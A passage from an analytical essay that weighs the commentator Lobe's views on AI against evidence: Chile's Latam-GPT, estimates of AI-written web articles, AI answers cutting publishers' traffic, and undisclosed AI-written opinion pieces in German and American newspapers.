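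The summary was also slightly early in reporting that Chile had developed the model. A month later, Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) described a team still working on it, and Chile launched it on 10 February 2026. "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu," President Gabriel Boric said in AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). But the developers reportedly trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, which supports Lobe's doubts about independence. Brookings argues that independence will depend on whether governments keep investing for years. Boric left office a month after the launch, so that decision soon passed to Chile's next government.

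### AI-written text on the web and in the press

In March 2024, under the headline "KI killt das Web" ("AI Is Killing the Web"), Lobe wrote that the net is overflowing with machine-made rubbish now that almost everyone can use AI. The economics support his claim. A page that earns a few cents from advertising doesn't cover the cost of a day's work by a person, but a program can write ten thousand such pages at a profit.

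In October 2025 Graphite, a firm that advises companies on search rankings, ran a detector over 65,000 English-language articles and estimated that AI had written about half of those published since late 2024. The true share is probably a little lower, because the detector also flagged about 4 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT. Half is as much as Lobe could have feared, but the share had stopped rising. People had written about 86 per cent of the articles that appeared in Google's results, so readers who arrive through a search engine see far less AI-written text than the total suggests.

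Good AI answers may endanger the web more than bad pages do, and the word "rubbish" does not cover that danger. When a search engine's AI answers a question, users have less reason to visit the site that supplied the information, and the site loses income. In the Reuters Institute's survey for 2026, 38 per cent of news executives were confident about journalism's prospects, down 22 percentage points from four years earlier, and AI answers in search were one of the main reasons.

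The word does fit a case from the taz of November 2025, in which automated news sites invented a relationship between a journalist and the rapper Kontra K. But it was already becoming less accurate for much AI writing. In OeAW's *AI Content* (2025), the technology researcher Jaro Krieger-Lamina discussed how hard it was getting to distinguish AI-generated texts and images from human work. Two years after "KI killt das Web", Lobe was writing about AI texts that had appeared in two of Germany's leading newspapers.

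In June 2026 German journalists argued for weeks over articles written by AI. After a case at the Berlin daily *Tagesspiegel*, Niewendick (2026) warned in *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus* that secret use of AI endangers trust. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had printed an AI-generated piece by Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia. Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, then replied to that paper's critics of AI with another AI-generated text, published in *Welt am Sonntag*.

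In *KI und Journalismus*, a commentary headed "Endlich ich!" ("Me at Last!"), Lobe (2026) attributes the excitement over AI to hurt pride. He calls AI a *Kränkung* of the author, the word Freud used for the blows that Copernicus and Darwin dealt to human vanity. Lobe writes that anyone can now produce a leading article without having attended a university or journalism school, and that this hurts the profession. He adds that language models are just statistics programs, even if people call them "large".

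Lobe's description of the mechanism is defensible. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the words so far, picks one and repeats the process. But "nothing but" gives little idea of what the program can do, and developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, which goes beyond imitating the statistics of existing text. Lobe's next clause raises a bigger problem for his argument. If a mere statistics program can write a leading article, then either the program is more than "mere" or leading articles were more predictable than their writers believed. His call for individuality, in contrast to AI's simulated objectivity, suggests the second explanation.

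A study of American newspapers suggests that Lobe was right to look at opinion pages. Jenna Russell and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran a detector over 186,000 articles from some 1,500 papers in 2025 and found that AI had written about 9 per cent of them wholly or partly. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces, where individuality is supposed to count most, were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. Many of the opinion pieces with AI text were by prominent guests, like Voigt. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles from across the papers and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

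Lobe's standard of individuality works less well outside the opinion pages. Someone who reads a report on a council meeting wants to know what the council decided, and the reporter's individuality mostly gets in the way. An AI can also imitate an individual voice on request, so the voice alone proves little. But an AI can't learn from old texts what happened in a closed meeting yesterday, which a reporter has to find out by talking to people. A better test might be whether the writer has found out something new and will take responsibility for it if it is wrong.

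Patrick Viol raised a different objection in the same debate, though not in reply to Lobe. In *Der Geist in der Maschine*, published in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, Viol (2026) argued that respected media constantly fall below journalistic standards without any help from AI, and that human authorship does not guarantee quality. This counts against those who would simply ban AI, but it hardly affects Lobe's complaint about simulated objectivity, which applies just as well to a dull editorial written by a person.

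A week before Lobe's commentary, Leclere (2026) argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* that structural problems make AI tempting to journalists and that detection software is no solution. A detector that wrongly flags one human-written text in a hundred would accuse ten innocent writers at a paper that prints a thousand articles a month. The new motto of the London *Times*, "fewer, better stories", appears as a recommendation in the photo caption of Lobe's commentary. That leaves the problem of money, because freelancers paid by the piece would earn less from fewer stories unless the fee for each one rose.
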